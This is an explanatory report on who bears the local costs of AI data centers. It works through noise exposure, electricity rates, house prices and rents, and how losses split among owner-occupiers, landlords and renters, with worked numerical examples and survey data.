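# Measuring who bears the local costs of AI data centers

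## Data centers, their local costs, and what it means to bear a cost

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies use data centers to store files, stream video and process payments, and increasingly to train AI models and run them for users. The places that host data centers gain tax revenue, construction work and a small number of permanent jobs. They also get noise, an altered landscape and possibly higher electricity bills.

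Those costs are hard to measure because house prices and rents respond to a new data center, which shifts part of the loss from one person to another. As a result, the family that hears the noise may not be the one that loses money.

### What stands on the site

A modern data center looks much like a warehouse from outside. Inside, racks of computers use roughly half of the electricity and cooling systems use about 40%, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service guide for US lawmakers. "Hyperscale" refers to very large facilities run by or for big cloud and AI companies. The usual threshold is 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, which is small compared with what companies now build. Wiseman (2026), writing for Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, cites a figure of about 3,650 acres for Meta's Hyperion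 campus in Louisiana, roughly the area of a large city's airport.

Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world. Much of what follows about neighbors comes from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an extensive study of the industry's local effects by the state legislature's audit body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). A small data center draws 5 to 20 megawatts of power and a larger one draws 100 or more, while a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10.

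Most of what neighbors notice comes from equipment outside the computer halls. Chillers, cooling towers and their fans stand on the roof or beside the building, and residents describe the sound as a constant drone or hum, like an industrial-scale home air conditioner. It bothers people more because it is constant than because it is loud, and it rarely exceeds local noise limits.

Nearly every site also keeps diesel generators in case the grid fails. Each is the size of a truck trailer. The median Virginia site has 35, and Wiseman mentions a site in Loudoun County with 245. Operators run them mainly for maintenance tests. Some newer data centers instead make their own electricity with gas turbines on the site, and neighbors live with these running for most hours of the year because they are the main power source.

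Neighbors also live with substations, transmission lines, security fences, floodlights and the size of the buildings themselves. One Virginia resident told JLARC's staff that the nearby data center looked like "a prison." Constructing a single building takes 12 to 18 months, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and a large campus can take seven years to finish. Heavy vehicles damaged one neighborhood's main access road and, residents reported, sometimes blocked school buses.

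Fewer people live with these effects than the volume of public argument might suggest. In Virginia, 29% of operating data center properties are within 200 feet of land zoned for homes, while more than 60% are over 500 feet away. JLARC found noise complaints at 15 or more sites, about a tenth of the total. Nationally, 92% of counties have no data center, according to Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026). The National Association of Realtors' *Is there a data center effect on real estate* cites a projection that by the end of 2027, slightly more than 2% of the homes sold in the United States will have a large working data center within five miles, over double the share in 2018.

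Planned data centers will also have different neighbors from existing ones. Wiseman cites a Pew Research Center count in which 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas and 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, a working paper from the Energy Institute at Haas in Berkeley, similarly finds that developers plan to build in census tracts about one-fifth as dense as tracts without data centers. The same study found no systematic tendency to pick poorer places or places with larger nonwhite populations, which distinguishes data centers from many other unwelcome facilities. Each new site may therefore have few neighbors, but they will often be people who had quiet and dark skies before.

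### How far each cost reaches

It helps to sort the local costs by distance, because distance decides who has to be in the accounts.

**Noise and other disamenities** reach about a mile from a data center, as a rule of thumb. A disamenity is a feature of a place that makes it worse to live in, such as noise, glare or an ugly view. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu 2026), a Princeton thesis, treats homes within 1.5 miles of a data center as exposed and compares them with homes 5 to 10 miles away. Some effects fade sooner: Wiseman describes a study that could detect warm air from a data center up to 500 meters away. But *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (The Close 2026), an article on a trade site for real estate agents, mentions a study in which the effect of hyperscale facilities on house prices faded only beyond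 about 14 kilometers, or nearly nine miles. Noise from a data center does not carry that far, so if the estimate holds up, home buyers are reacting to something besides noise.

Data centers can affect electricity rates across a utility's whole territory, or beyond. An electricity rate is the price per kilowatt-hour that a class of customers pays. Most data centers buy their power from the local utility, and a state or local regulator approves rates that cover the utility's costs across its service area. If the utility builds a new line to serve a data center and the data center's payments don't cover the cost, the other customers make up the difference. A household 80 miles away pays the same increase as the household across the road. If the payments exceed the cost, everyone else's rates can fall.

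Wholesale markets spread the effect further. The grid operator PJM covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, with more than 65 million people, and auctions among power plants help set what those people pay. Heavy demand in northern Virginia can therefore raise bills in Ohio. JLARC projected that a typical residential customer of Dominion Energy, a large Virginia utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation. Researchers dispute how much data centers have added to bills so far.

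**Housing demand and taxes (county or tax district).** New workers need homes, and a growing local economy attracts more people. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found lasting increases in employment and house prices where data centers grew. A typical 250,000-square-foot building has only about 50 permanent full-time workers, so much of the direct housing demand comes from construction and ends when construction does. Higher house prices benefit homeowners at the expense of people who hope to buy, and tenants pay more if rents also rise.

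A data center's local taxes go to the locality where it is built. In the five Virginia localities with fairly mature data center markets, the industry supplied from under 1% to 31% of local revenue. A household just over the county line may hear the same hum but get none of that revenue. Virginia's exemption from state sales tax saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and that forgone revenue affects taxpayers across the state.

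Some costs of data centers extend well beyond the local area. Bove (2026), in *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*, reports the economist Nicholas Muller's estimate that powering US data centers caused $25 billion of pollution and climate damage in a year. Most of that harm falls on people downwind of power plants and on future generations, wherever they live. Turbines and generators at the data center itself are the exception, because their exhaust reaches the neighbors first.

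### Who ends up poorer

Economists use *incidence* to mean who is worse off and who is better off after prices, rents and bills have adjusted. Incidence differs from exposure, which a sound meter at a bedroom window can establish without showing who is worse off after those adjustments.

Suppose a tenant rents a house for $1,500 a month. A data center opens down the road, and the tenant now hears it every night and would pay $50 a month to be rid of the sound. When the lease ends, the landlord can't find anyone to rent the house at the old price, because similar houses a few miles away rent for the same amount and are quiet. The landlord lowers the rent to $1,450. The tenant still hears the hum, but saving $50 a month makes up for it. The landlord, who may live in another state and never hear the hum, loses $600 a year in rent.

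For the same noise, the tenant would have borne the entire cost if the rent had stayed at $1,500, and the tenant and landlord would have split it if the rent had dropped by $25.

The mechanism depends on tenants being able to move somewhere quieter, which is one reason it matters how wide an area a cost affects. A tenant in a noisy house can bargain for lower rent because there are quiet houses nearby. When a utility raises its rates across a whole territory, every house there becomes more expensive to run, and a tenant who pays the electricity bill has much less to bargain with.

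Quiet isn't sold separately, so researchers have to infer its price. *Hedonic pricing* means estimating what people pay for a feature of a home by comparing the prices of homes that differ in that feature. If two houses match in size, age, condition and schools, and the one near a data center's cooling fans sells for $12,000 less, $12,000 is an estimate of what buyers will pay to avoid the fans.

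The difficulty in comparing home values is finding places that match except for their data centers. In figures that Real Estate News took from a National Association of Realtors report, the median home value was $431,750 in counties with ten or more data centers and $174,500 in counties with none. That gap doesn't show how much data centers add to a home's value, because many of those counties already had higher incomes and faster job growth before the data centers came. County figures also combine the homes next to a data center with thousands of homes far from it, which can hide any effect on the nearest ones.

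*Capitalization* is the turning of a lasting yearly cost or benefit into a one-time change in the price of property. Whoever buys a house buys the right to all its future rent, or to live there without paying any. A dollar of rent next year is worth less than a dollar today, and the discount rate expresses how much less: it is roughly the yearly return the buyer could earn on a comparable investment. With yearly rent R and discount rate r, the house is worth

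R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + R/(1 + r)³ + …

If the rent stays the same forever, this endless sum comes to a short formula:

**price = yearly rent / discount rate**

The house in the example earns $18,000 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, it is worth $18,000 / 0.05 = $360,000. After the data center opens, it earns $17,400 a year and is worth $348,000. Its value falls by $12,000 as soon as buyers account for the $600 annual loss. The two figures describe the same loss, so adding them would count it twice.

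The formula is a simplification, because R should be rent after upkeep and taxes, and real rents change over time. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4%, the same $600 a year lowers the price by $15,000. Temporary costs lower the price by less. If a buyer would pay $600 a year to avoid construction noise and expects it to end after seven years, the noise would lower the price by only about $3,500 at 5%.

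### Why the split matters now

Opposition to data centers grew quickly during 2026. In a March survey by the polling company Gallup, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their local area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant.

Other pollsters report different levels of opposition, partly because they ask different questions of different people, so the trend within a single series is the better guide. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 61% opposition in early summer, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March, with a quarter of respondents taking neither side. In October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28%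 in January, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). In the most recent poll, from mid-November, 57% of likely voters would oppose local construction, up from 52% in July, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

Local costs seem a more likely explanation for the rise than a general souring on AI, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center found views of AI's effect on the country essentially unchanged over the same months. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compared Pew surveys from January and August. The share of adults calling data centers mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and the share calling them mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30% to 49%. Few of these adults are likely to live near a large data center yet, so their answers mostly reflect what they expect and are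 weak evidence about the size of any actual loss.

The opposition still has consequences. GlobeSt's *Community resistance drives new data center legislation* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a tracking project, counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. New York's governor approved a one-year statewide moratorium on new projects. POLITICO reported that in October President Trump, a strong supporter of the industry, urged developers to pay a "dividend" to the communities that host their data centers.

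Deciding who should receive such a payment requires knowing how far rents near the site have fallen. Suppose a developer sends $600 a year to the occupants of each house within a mile. If annual rents there have already dropped by $600, the tenant in the example is compensated twice, through lower rent and the check, while the landlord who lost $12,000 gets nothing. If the developer pays the owners instead and rents have not moved, the landlord is compensated for a loss that never happened, while the tenant still hears the hum and pays the old rent.

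## Working out who loses: owner-occupiers, landlords and renters

For a single home, let *v* be the yearly amount the occupant would pay to be rid of the disamenity, *d* the fall in the home's yearly rent, and *r* the discount rate.

A renter puts up with a nuisance worth v and saves d in rent, so the renter loses v − d a year. The landlord collects d less each year, which lowers the value of the property by d/r if the fall is permanent. Between them they lose

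**(v − d) + d = v**

The fall in rent does not change the total loss, because it only moves part of that loss from the renter to the landlord. The share it moves, d/v, is the *rent pass-through*.

An owner-occupier is both landlord and tenant, so the household bears all of v. It loses v for each year it stays. If it sells, it escapes the nuisance but gets less for the house, by v/r if buyers dislike the nuisance as much as it does. It never bears both losses for the same years.

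### One home worked through

Take a house worth $400,000 that rents for $20,000 a year, which fits a discount rate of 5%. A data center opens nearby, and the occupants would pay $120 a month, or $1,440 a year, to be rid of the noise. If buyers take the whole nuisance into account, the price falls by $1,440 / 0.05 = $28,800, or 7.2%. If the nuisance is also fully passed through to rent, the rent falls by the same 7.2%, because the price is the rent divided by a fixed rate.

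If the house has a tenant, the split depends on pass-through:

| Rent pass-through | Fall in yearly rent (d) | Renter's yearly loss (v − d) | Landlord's yearly loss (d) | Same landlord loss as capital (d/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,440 | $0 | $1,440 | $28,800 |
| 50% | $720 | $720 | $720 | $14,400 |
| 0% | $0 | $1,440 | $0 | $0 |

An owner-occupier who stays in the house loses $1,440 a year in all three cases. One who sells for $371,200 and buys an identical house in a quiet place for $400,000 pays $28,800, plus moving costs, to get away from the hum.

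Whether owners sell or stay depends on how much they mind the noise compared with buyers. Someone who would pay $3,000 a year for quiet loses the equivalent of $60,000 by staying, so they lose less by selling at a $28,800 discount. An owner who is hard of hearing may lose nothing by staying, but the house is still worth $28,800 less, which matters if they sell it, borrow against it or leave it to their children.

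House prices and rents can't diverge much for long if homes switch easily between owners and tenants. Suppose the house sells for $371,200 but still rents for $20,000 a year. An investor could buy it and earn 5.4% a year instead of 5%, so investors would bid the price back up. If the gap lasts, rents may be about to fall, the homes people rent may differ from the ones they buy, or buyers may mind the noise more than renters do.

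### What sets rent pass-through

The theoretical case for 100% pass-through comes from *Wages, rents, and the quality of life* (Roback, 1982). Its model assumes that people are identical and can move at no cost. People would leave any place that made them worse off, so rents and wages adjust until everyone is equally well off everywhere. The model compares cities, but a tenant near a data center can move three miles and keep the same job, so there is little reason for wages to change, and all of the adjustment is in rent.

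**Moving costs** weaken this result. Krupka and Donaldson's *Wages, Rents and Heterogeneous Moving Costs* keeps Roback's assumption of identical preferences but lets the cost of moving vary from person to person. Moving is harder for people who have friends nearby, have a job that would be hard to replace, or don't know what life elsewhere would be like. Some tenants will stay even if the rent hasn't fallen enough to make up for the noise, so landlords can fill their homes with a smaller rent cut. The cost of moving also limits how much a tenant can lose. A tenant who could move for $2,000 and loses $720 a year by staying would do better to leave if the noise will last three more years, because staying would mean losing $2,160.

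Once moving is costly, Krupka and Donaldson show, rents also depend on the supply of housing. A little algebra shows how, for a neighborhood too small to affect rents elsewhere. Let *a* be the percentage of tenants who leave for each dollar of yearly loss that lower rent hasn't made up, and *b* the percentage of homes that owners take off the rental market for each dollar that the rent falls. The remaining homes fill when the two percentages match, so a(v − d) = bd, which gives

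**rent pass-through = d/v = a / (a + b)**

If every $100 of loss not offset by lower rent drives out 1% of tenants, and every $100 fall in rent removes 0.25% of homes, pass-through is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. The rent falls by $1,152 and the tenant bears the remaining $288. As with a tax, the side that can leave more easily bears less of the loss.

*Where does Air Quality Matter?* (Chakma and Krause, 2024) found evidence that housing supply has this effect when a place improves. It studied US neighborhoods where federal rules had forced cuts in fine-particle pollution. In the markets where building is hardest, a one-unit fall in pollution raised house prices by 8.7%. Where building is easiest, the same fall had no statistically significant effect on prices, but population rose by 5.7%. Accounting for housing supply raised the estimated value of cleaner air by 12% to 117%, depending on the method.

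Those figures don't apply directly to a new nuisance, because builders can add houses when demand rises, but existing houses remain when it falls. *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, a study of how local economic changes affect workers, includes this durability in its model. In an established neighborhood, *b* is therefore likely to be small, which favors high pass-through as long as some tenants are willing to move. On open land, builders can build fewer homes than planned, and the landowner takes part of the loss. Rural data center sites are more likely to fit this case.

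**Differing tastes** complicate the meaning of v. Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, supplied the theory behind hedonic pricing. A house is a bundle of characteristics that the seller can't sell separately. A household's bid for a bundle is the most it could pay and still reach a given level of well-being. The household chooses the home that gives it the highest level it can reach at market prices, and its bid for that home at that level equals the market price. Households with similar bids choose similar homes, so the people who mind noise least tend to live in the noisy ones.

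Suppose a data center's hum reaches 100 rental homes in a town where 150 tenants don't mind it and everyone else would pay $1,440 a year to avoid it. After enough people have moved, tenants who don't mind can fill all 100 homes, so rents need not fall. The original tenants who did mind have either paid to move or stayed and lost $1,440 a year. Now suppose the hum reaches 300 homes. Landlords have to attract some people who dislike it, so annual rents fall by $1,440 on all 300 homes, and the 150 tenants who don't mind each gain that amount. The rent discount depends on how much the last household that landlords need to attract values quiet, which may differ from how much the original tenants valued it.

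Income affects this sorting too. In *Residential Sorting and the Incidence of Local Public Goods*, Sullivan (2017) modeled households of different incomes choosing among three communities. When the middle one improves, richer households move in and bid up housing costs, and poorer residents leave if they value the improvement much less than richer households do. Earlier models ruled this out because they had only two communities, which left poorer residents of the improving one with nowhere cheaper to go. In Los Angeles, where industrial air pollution dropped suddenly after 2000, Sullivan estimated that 9% of low-income households left the area because the air had improved.

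The same logic in reverse suggests that a data center could draw lower-income households toward it by making homes cheaper. There is some evidence that other kinds of nuisance change who lives nearby. *Distributional Effects of Environmental and Energy Policy* (Fullerton 2008) describes a study of four contaminated sites in which the share of young children nearby fell in the decade after the contamination became public, while the share of older people rose. A survey of people living next to a data center five years after it opens may therefore miss many of those who lost the most.

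**Leases and rent control** keep rents from falling even when tenants are willing to move. A tenant with eleven months left on a lease bears $1,320 of the first year's nuisance, whatever happens to the rent at renewal. Rent control can extend that period for years. Suppose the house would rent for $20,000 a year on the open market, but the law caps its rent at $17,000. The hum lowers the market rent to $18,560, which is still above the cap, so the landlord still charges $17,000. The tenant bears the full $1,440 a year, and the landlord loses nothing until the house leaves rent control.

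A shortage of quiet housing can make pass-through look higher than it is. If noise reaches a large share of a town's rental homes, tenants compete for the quiet ones that remain. Suppose rents rise by $480 a year for quiet homes and fall by $960 a year for noisy ones. The $1,440 gap equals the value of quiet, so nobody gains by moving, but tenants in both kinds of home are $480 a year worse off. A researcher who only compared noisy homes with quiet ones would see a $1,440 discount and wrongly conclude that landlords had borne the whole loss.

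Theory therefore allows almost any value between 0% and 100%, and studies of air pollution also disagree. Grainger (2012), in *The distributional effects of pollution regulations*, found that cleaner air raised rents by about half as much, in percentage terms, as it raised the values of owner-occupied homes. Sullivan found similar increases in both.

Measured pass-through also depends on how researchers convert a price change into a yearly amount. Bento, Freedman and Lang, in *Redistribution, Delegation, and Regulators' Incentives*, used the payments on a 30-year mortgage at 8%. By that method, a $28,800 price loss equals about $2,560 a year instead of $1,440, so a $720 fall in yearly rent counts as 28% pass-through instead of 50%. Researchers can avoid the conversion by comparing percentage changes in prices and rents, as long as the two would otherwise change by the same percentage.

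### The owner when the news arrives

Suppose the owner of the $400,000 house sells it for $371,200 the week after everyone learns that the data center is coming. The seller bears the whole loss, even if they never hear the data center. The buyer will live with the hum for years, but the $28,800 discount makes up for it. An investor who buys the house at that price and rents it out for $18,560 a year also earns the normal 5%.

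Fullerton makes the same point about cleaner air. Whoever owns property when the change becomes known gets the entire capital gain, even if they sell and leave before the air improves. Fullerton adds in a footnote that this is strictly true only when the supply of land is fixed.

The size of the first price drop depends on how soon buyers expect the noise and how sure they are of it. If they are certain the noise will start in two years, the price falls by $28,800 / 1.05², or about $26,100. If they think the developer has an even chance of getting permission, the price falls by about half that, $13,050. Anyone who sells at that point bears the $13,050 loss even if the county later rejects the project, in which case the buyer gets the gain.

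All of this depends on buyers knowing about the data center. Someone who visits on a day when the fans are running slowly and pays the full $400,000 takes over the loss from the seller. Tenants can make the same mistake, but they can correct it more cheaply by leaving when the lease ends.

### A local boom reverses the signs

A data center can also raise demand for housing. If rents across the county rise by $1,000 a year, each renter pays $1,000 more a year and landlords collect $1,000 more per home. If the increase lasts, it adds $20,000 to the value of each home at a 5% discount rate. Owner-occupiers gain that $20,000 too, but they still need somewhere to live, and similar houses nearby have also become more expensive. They can spend the gain only by borrowing against the house, moving to a smaller one or moving to a place without the boom.

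Higher pay may make up for the higher rent. Hornbeck and Moretti (2019), in *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth*, studied US cities where manufacturing became more productive. They found that higher living costs largely offset renters' extra earnings, while homeowners gained substantially. In the published version (2024), they emphasized the gains more, reporting that local workers were better off even after paying more for housing. Renters near a data center may do less well than renters in those cities, because data centers have few permanent jobs and, as Alvarez and colleagues found, the effects on construction are stronger in the short run.

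Data center tax revenue can raise rents by making a place better to live in. If the county spends the money on schools, families will pay more to live there. A tenant then gains only if the better schools are worth more to them than the rent increase, so a tenant without children can easily lose. Bento and colleagues apply the same test to renters whose air became cleaner.

A nuisance and a boom often arrive together, and a small change in price can then hide large losses. Suppose the boom adds $1,000 to the yearly rent of every house in the county, while the data center's hum takes $1,440 a year off the rent of the nearest houses. A nearby house then rents for $440 a year less and sells for $8,800 less. Its tenant bears a nuisance worth $1,440 a year but saves only $440 in rent, and so is $1,000 a year worse off, as are tenants in the rest of the county. An owner-occupier who sells and leaves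 the county loses $8,800. One who wants to move to a quiet house in the county gets $391,200 for the noisy one and has to pay $420,000.

### Reading prices and rents together

The table below gives the most likely reading of each pair of movements. Each reading is a starting point, since more than one cause can produce the same pair. "Rises" and "falls" are relative to what would have happened without the data center, which is difficult to establish. "Owners" are the people who owned property when news of the data center arrived.

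| House prices | Rents | Likely explanation | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall by a similar percentage | A lasting nuisance with high pass-through | Owners and landlords lose; lower rent makes up most of the renters' loss |
| Fall | No change | Leases or moving costs hold rents up, or buyers mind more than renters | Owners lose; renters who mind the nuisance bear all of it; landlords lose if they sell |
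| Fall | Rise | Construction workers fill rental homes while buyers expect a lasting nuisance | Renters pay more and live with the noise; landlords gain for now; owners lose |
| No change | Fall | A temporary nuisance, such as construction noise | Landlords lose some rent; renters recover part or all of their loss |
| No change | No change | Little nuisance, or a nuisance and a boom that cancel out | Occupants who mind the noise lose, including renters |
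| No change | Rise | A temporary shortage of rental homes | Renters lose and landlords gain until it ends |
| Rise | Fall | Developers want the land, though the homes are worse to live in | Owners who sell gain; renters pay less but may lose their homes |
| Rise | No change | Buyers expect growth that hasn't reached rents yet | Owners gain; renters who hoped to buy lose |
| Rise | Rise | A local boom or better public services | Owners and landlords gain; renters lose unless better pay or services make up for it |

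An average can combine several of these rows. Liu found almost no average effect on house prices across all the sites in Virginia and Texas, and attributes this to the mix of cases in the sample.

### Counting each loss once

The easiest mistake in these accounts is to count the noise twice by adding its annual cost to the fall in house prices. Buyers pay less because of the noise, so the $28,800 price loss already includes the harm from every future year of it. An analyst who adds a noise cost of $1,440 a year forever, which is also worth $28,800 today, will report a loss of $57,600 for one house.

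An owner who hears the hum for ten years and then sells at a discount does not lose twice. The owner bears the first ten years of the nuisance directly and compensates the buyer for the rest through the lower price. At a 5% discount rate, ten years of a nuisance that costs $1,440 a year are worth about $11,120 today, and a $28,800 reduction in the sale price in year ten is worth about $17,680 today. Together they come to $28,800.

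Adding up price losses alone can also give the wrong total, because it leaves out renters' losses. Suppose there are 100 houses like the one in the example, 60 with owner-occupiers and 40 with tenants, and rent pass-through is 50%. The owner-occupiers lose $28,800 each, or $1,728,000 in total, and the landlords lose $14,400 each, or $576,000 in total. Each tenant still bears $720 a year, which would be worth another $576,000 across the 40 houses if it never ended. The full loss is $2,880,000, or $28,800 per house. The correct addition to the price losses is v − d for each rented home, which is the part of the nuisance that the tenant's lower rent doesn't offset.

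## Measuring exposure and putting a price on noise

In a real neighborhood, nobody knows v, the yearly amount an occupant would pay to be rid of the nuisance. Researchers can estimate the part of v due to noise by working out how much sound reaches each home and applying a price per decibel from other housing markets.

### The data to collect

Measuring noise exposure starts with recording where the noisy equipment stands. Coordinates for the front gate aren't enough, because on a campus of several hundred acres the cooling plant can be half a mile from it.

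A site's capacity in megawatts shows roughly how much heat it has to remove, since nearly all the electricity it draws becomes heat. How much noise that makes depends on the type of facility. In their evidence review, *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, the Harvard biostatisticians Bray and Dominici (2026) consider cooling design the best candidate for predicting a site's noise. Engineering estimates put the noisiest air-cooled equipment 15 to 30 decibels above designs that need few large fans, though nobody has yet compared working facilities. Sites that run gas turbines around the clock belong in a separate category.

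Each site also needs dates for its announcement, the start of construction and the start of operation. Buyers can react to the announcement, trucks arrive when construction starts and the hum begins when the site starts operating, so researchers have to specify which date their regression uses.

Existing lists of data centers have gaps. In *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber used a commercial dataset of 5,105 campuses compiled from permits, utility filings, press releases and satellite images. It gave the capacity of only about half of them, so they filled in the rest with averages, mostly for the same state and year. Those averages work for national totals but are of little use for estimating the noise at a particular fence. The dataset also includes planned sites, many of which may never open. If they all did, US data centers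 would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than three times the 606 that the consulting firm McKinsey projected.

The basic record for neighbors is the number of homes in each band of distance from the data center, split into owner-occupied and rented. Census blocks are small enough for this count in a town, but a rural block can cover square miles with all its houses along one road. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), a study of air pollution near Memphis, addresses this problem by allocating the census population to individual buildings.

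A sound reading from before construction is the one piece of data researchers can't collect later. In *The thousand-dollar line*, a commentary on 73 noise rules in 43 Virginia jurisdictions, Turner (2026) found no locality that requires developers to take one. Turner puts the cost of a reading at a few thousand dollars.

### Who lives near data centers

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues matched each site to its census tract, an area that typically holds about 4,000 people. They used 2020 figures throughout, so the differences between periods come from where companies build, not from changes in the tracts.

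| Average for census tracts | No data center | Opened 2010–2023 | Opened 2024–2025 | Planned 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer | about 2,080 | 1,534 | 610 | 383 |
| Median income | about $85,700 | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 |
| Share in poverty | 14% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| Share non-Hispanic white | 58% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Share rural | about 23% | 8% | 22% | 41% |

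Host tracts have had higher incomes than other tracts in all three periods. Sites that opened from 2010 to 2023 were in tracts with a larger nonwhite share than average, while planned sites are in slightly whiter ones. The study links the falling incomes of the newest host tracts to the move into the countryside. Incomes rise from the city to the outer suburbs, then fall in the most thinly populated areas.

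The number of people with a claim depends on population density. If people were spread evenly, a circle with a half-mile radius would hold about 3,100 people at the density of the 2010–2023 tracts and about 780 at the density of the planned ones.

National averages can be badly wrong for a single site. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* counts about 116,000 residents under the pollution hotspot from the Memphis-area turbines. Of these residents, 76% are non-Hispanic Black and 27% are poor, compared with 52% and 18% in Shelby County, Tennessee, where most of them live. A tract average can also differ from the average for the homes nearest the site. The national study has no data on how many of the neighbors are renters.

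### Decibels and day-night averages

The decibel (dB) scale is logarithmic. If *I* is the intensity of a sound and *I₀* is a fixed reference close to the faintest sound people can hear, then

**level in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(I / I₀)**

A sound ten decibels (dB) higher has ten times the intensity, and people hear it as roughly twice as loud. Two machines that each produce 50 dB make 53 dB together, because the intensity doubles. A 50 dB machine next to a 60 dB road raises the total to only 60.4 dB.

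Noise also varies over the day, so regulators average it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the day-night average sound level, or DNL, which averages sound energy over 24 hours after adding 10 dB to everything between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. With 15 daytime hours and 9 at night,

**DNL = 10 × log₁₀[(15 × 10^(day/10) + 9 × 10^((night + 10)/10)) / 24]**

where *day* and *night* are the average levels in those hours. For a source that runs constantly at the same level, the formula reduces to that level plus 6.4 dB.

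### Why a meter can miss the hum

Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, written dBA. People hear low tones poorly, so A-weighting subtracts about 39 dB from the reading at 31.5 hertz, about 19 dB at 100 hertz and nothing at 1,000 hertz. A 100-hertz tone at 65 dB therefore reads as 46 dBA.

Turner argues that a dBA meter subtracts most of the noise that people near data centers complain about. His example is a tone at 31.5 hertz, but the documented tones are somewhat higher. Bray and Dominici found that complaints most often involve tones between about 70 and 140 hertz, where A-weighting, the adjustment a dBA meter applies, subtracts roughly 15 to 25 dB. These tones come mostly from fans and from transformers, which hum at 120 hertz in North America. A fan's tone in hertz equals its number of blades times its revolutions per minute, divided by 60, so a six-bladed fan turning at 1,180 revolutions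 per minute produces a tone at 118 hertz. Acoustics consultants identified that tone in broadcast audio from a North Dakota data center. In Chandler, Arizona, however, the tone was between 630 and 1,000 hertz, where A-weighting makes little difference.

A dBA reading discounts low-frequency sound because people hear it less well. But low-frequency sound travels farther, bends around barriers and passes through walls more easily than high-frequency sound, so an outdoor dBA reading can understate what someone hears in bed. A steady tone also bothers people more than noise spread across many frequencies at the same level, and the usual international standard adds 3 to 6 dB to the measured level to account for this.

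A second reading with C-weighting, which subtracts much less at low frequencies, helps detect low-frequency noise that dBA understates. Under a German standard, a gap of 20 dB between the two readings is a sign that dBA alone is not enough. JLARC recommended that Virginia's legislature consider expressly allowing localities to use low-frequency measures for data centers and to require sound modeling before approving a project.

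### Measured and modeled sound

Reliable noise readings from data centers are scarce. Bray and Dominici graded the published figures by source and found none from a peer-reviewed study with calibrated instruments. The reported levels run from 39 dBA to above 70 dBA, but they mix readings taken at homes with readings taken at property lines, often with residents' own meters. At Great Oak, a Virginia subdivision beside Amazon data centers, levels fell from about 58–65 dBA to about 48–55 dBA after the company refitted its fans. The published figures also overrepresent noisy sites, because people rarely measure noise at data centers that draw no complaints.

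A careful-looking noise reading can still be misleading. *Data Centers* (2026), a critique of how researchers generalize about the industry's effects, discusses a study that reported 28.0 dB about 60 meters from a data center in Ashburn, Virginia, which would be quieter than most bedrooms. The researchers used a phone app and a workplace measure that spreads the noise over an eight-hour shift, so 15 minutes of steady noise comes out 15 dB too low.

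A meter also picks up other noise, including traffic. At a Microsoft site in Australia, consultants with calibrated equipment couldn't isolate the data center's noise at the nearest homes because roads and other industry drowned it out. A model starts from the noise of each fan and transformer and calculates how the sound spreads, so it can separate the sources and predict the noise of a data center that hasn't been built yet. Bray and Dominici suggest allowing for errors of 5 to 8 dB at homes.

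Terrain is one source of error. In *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center*, Buxton (2026) simulated a 100-hertz source at a construction site in a Pennsylvania river valley. Slopes facing the site were louder than distance alone would predict, while homes behind the ridges were much quieter. Warmer air above cooler air at the ground, which often occurs at night, added 2 to 3 dB in places. The source was hypothetical, with an assumed level of 100 dB at 10 meters, so the pattern of louder and quieter areas is more useful than the simulated decibel levels.

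### What is known about health

Noise from roads, railways and aircraft causes annoyance and disturbs sleep, and researchers have linked it to heart disease. The evidence on low-frequency noise is more limited. Bray and Dominici cite a systematic review that found consistent associations with annoyance but only suggestive evidence on sleep and other outcomes.

Bray and Dominici found no epidemiological study of people living near data centers. Residents near a turbine-powered site in Sterling, Virginia, report low-frequency vibration as well as a hum. Such reports are good evidence that the noise bothers people, but they can't show whether it makes them ill. Because the sound resembles noise that causes trouble elsewhere, Bray and Dominici treat harm to health as a plausible hypothesis.

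People tend to mind a noise less if they think they benefit from its source or that the decision to put the source there was fair, which makes it harder to apply a value of v from one community to another. House prices also leave out any health damage that nobody has discovered yet.

### What home sales say about a decibel

Comparing noisy homes with quiet ones at a single point in time can give badly wrong estimates of how noise affects prices. In Phoenix, when a comparison adjusted only for property features and distance from the airport, prices were estimated to be 3.5% lower for each extra decibel of aircraft noise. In *Valuing Noise Pollution*, Kuminoff and Mandia (2025) compared the same houses before and after the noise changed and estimated a 1.2% drop per decibel.

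They could do this because the FAA moved the city's flight paths overnight on September 18, 2014, without warning the public. Some neighborhoods became louder and others quieter, while the airport stayed as busy and as close as before. They modeled the noise from about 888,000 flights and followed 24,010 houses that sold both before and after the change. The 1.2% applies above a DNL of 55 dB, and they found no effect on prices below that level.

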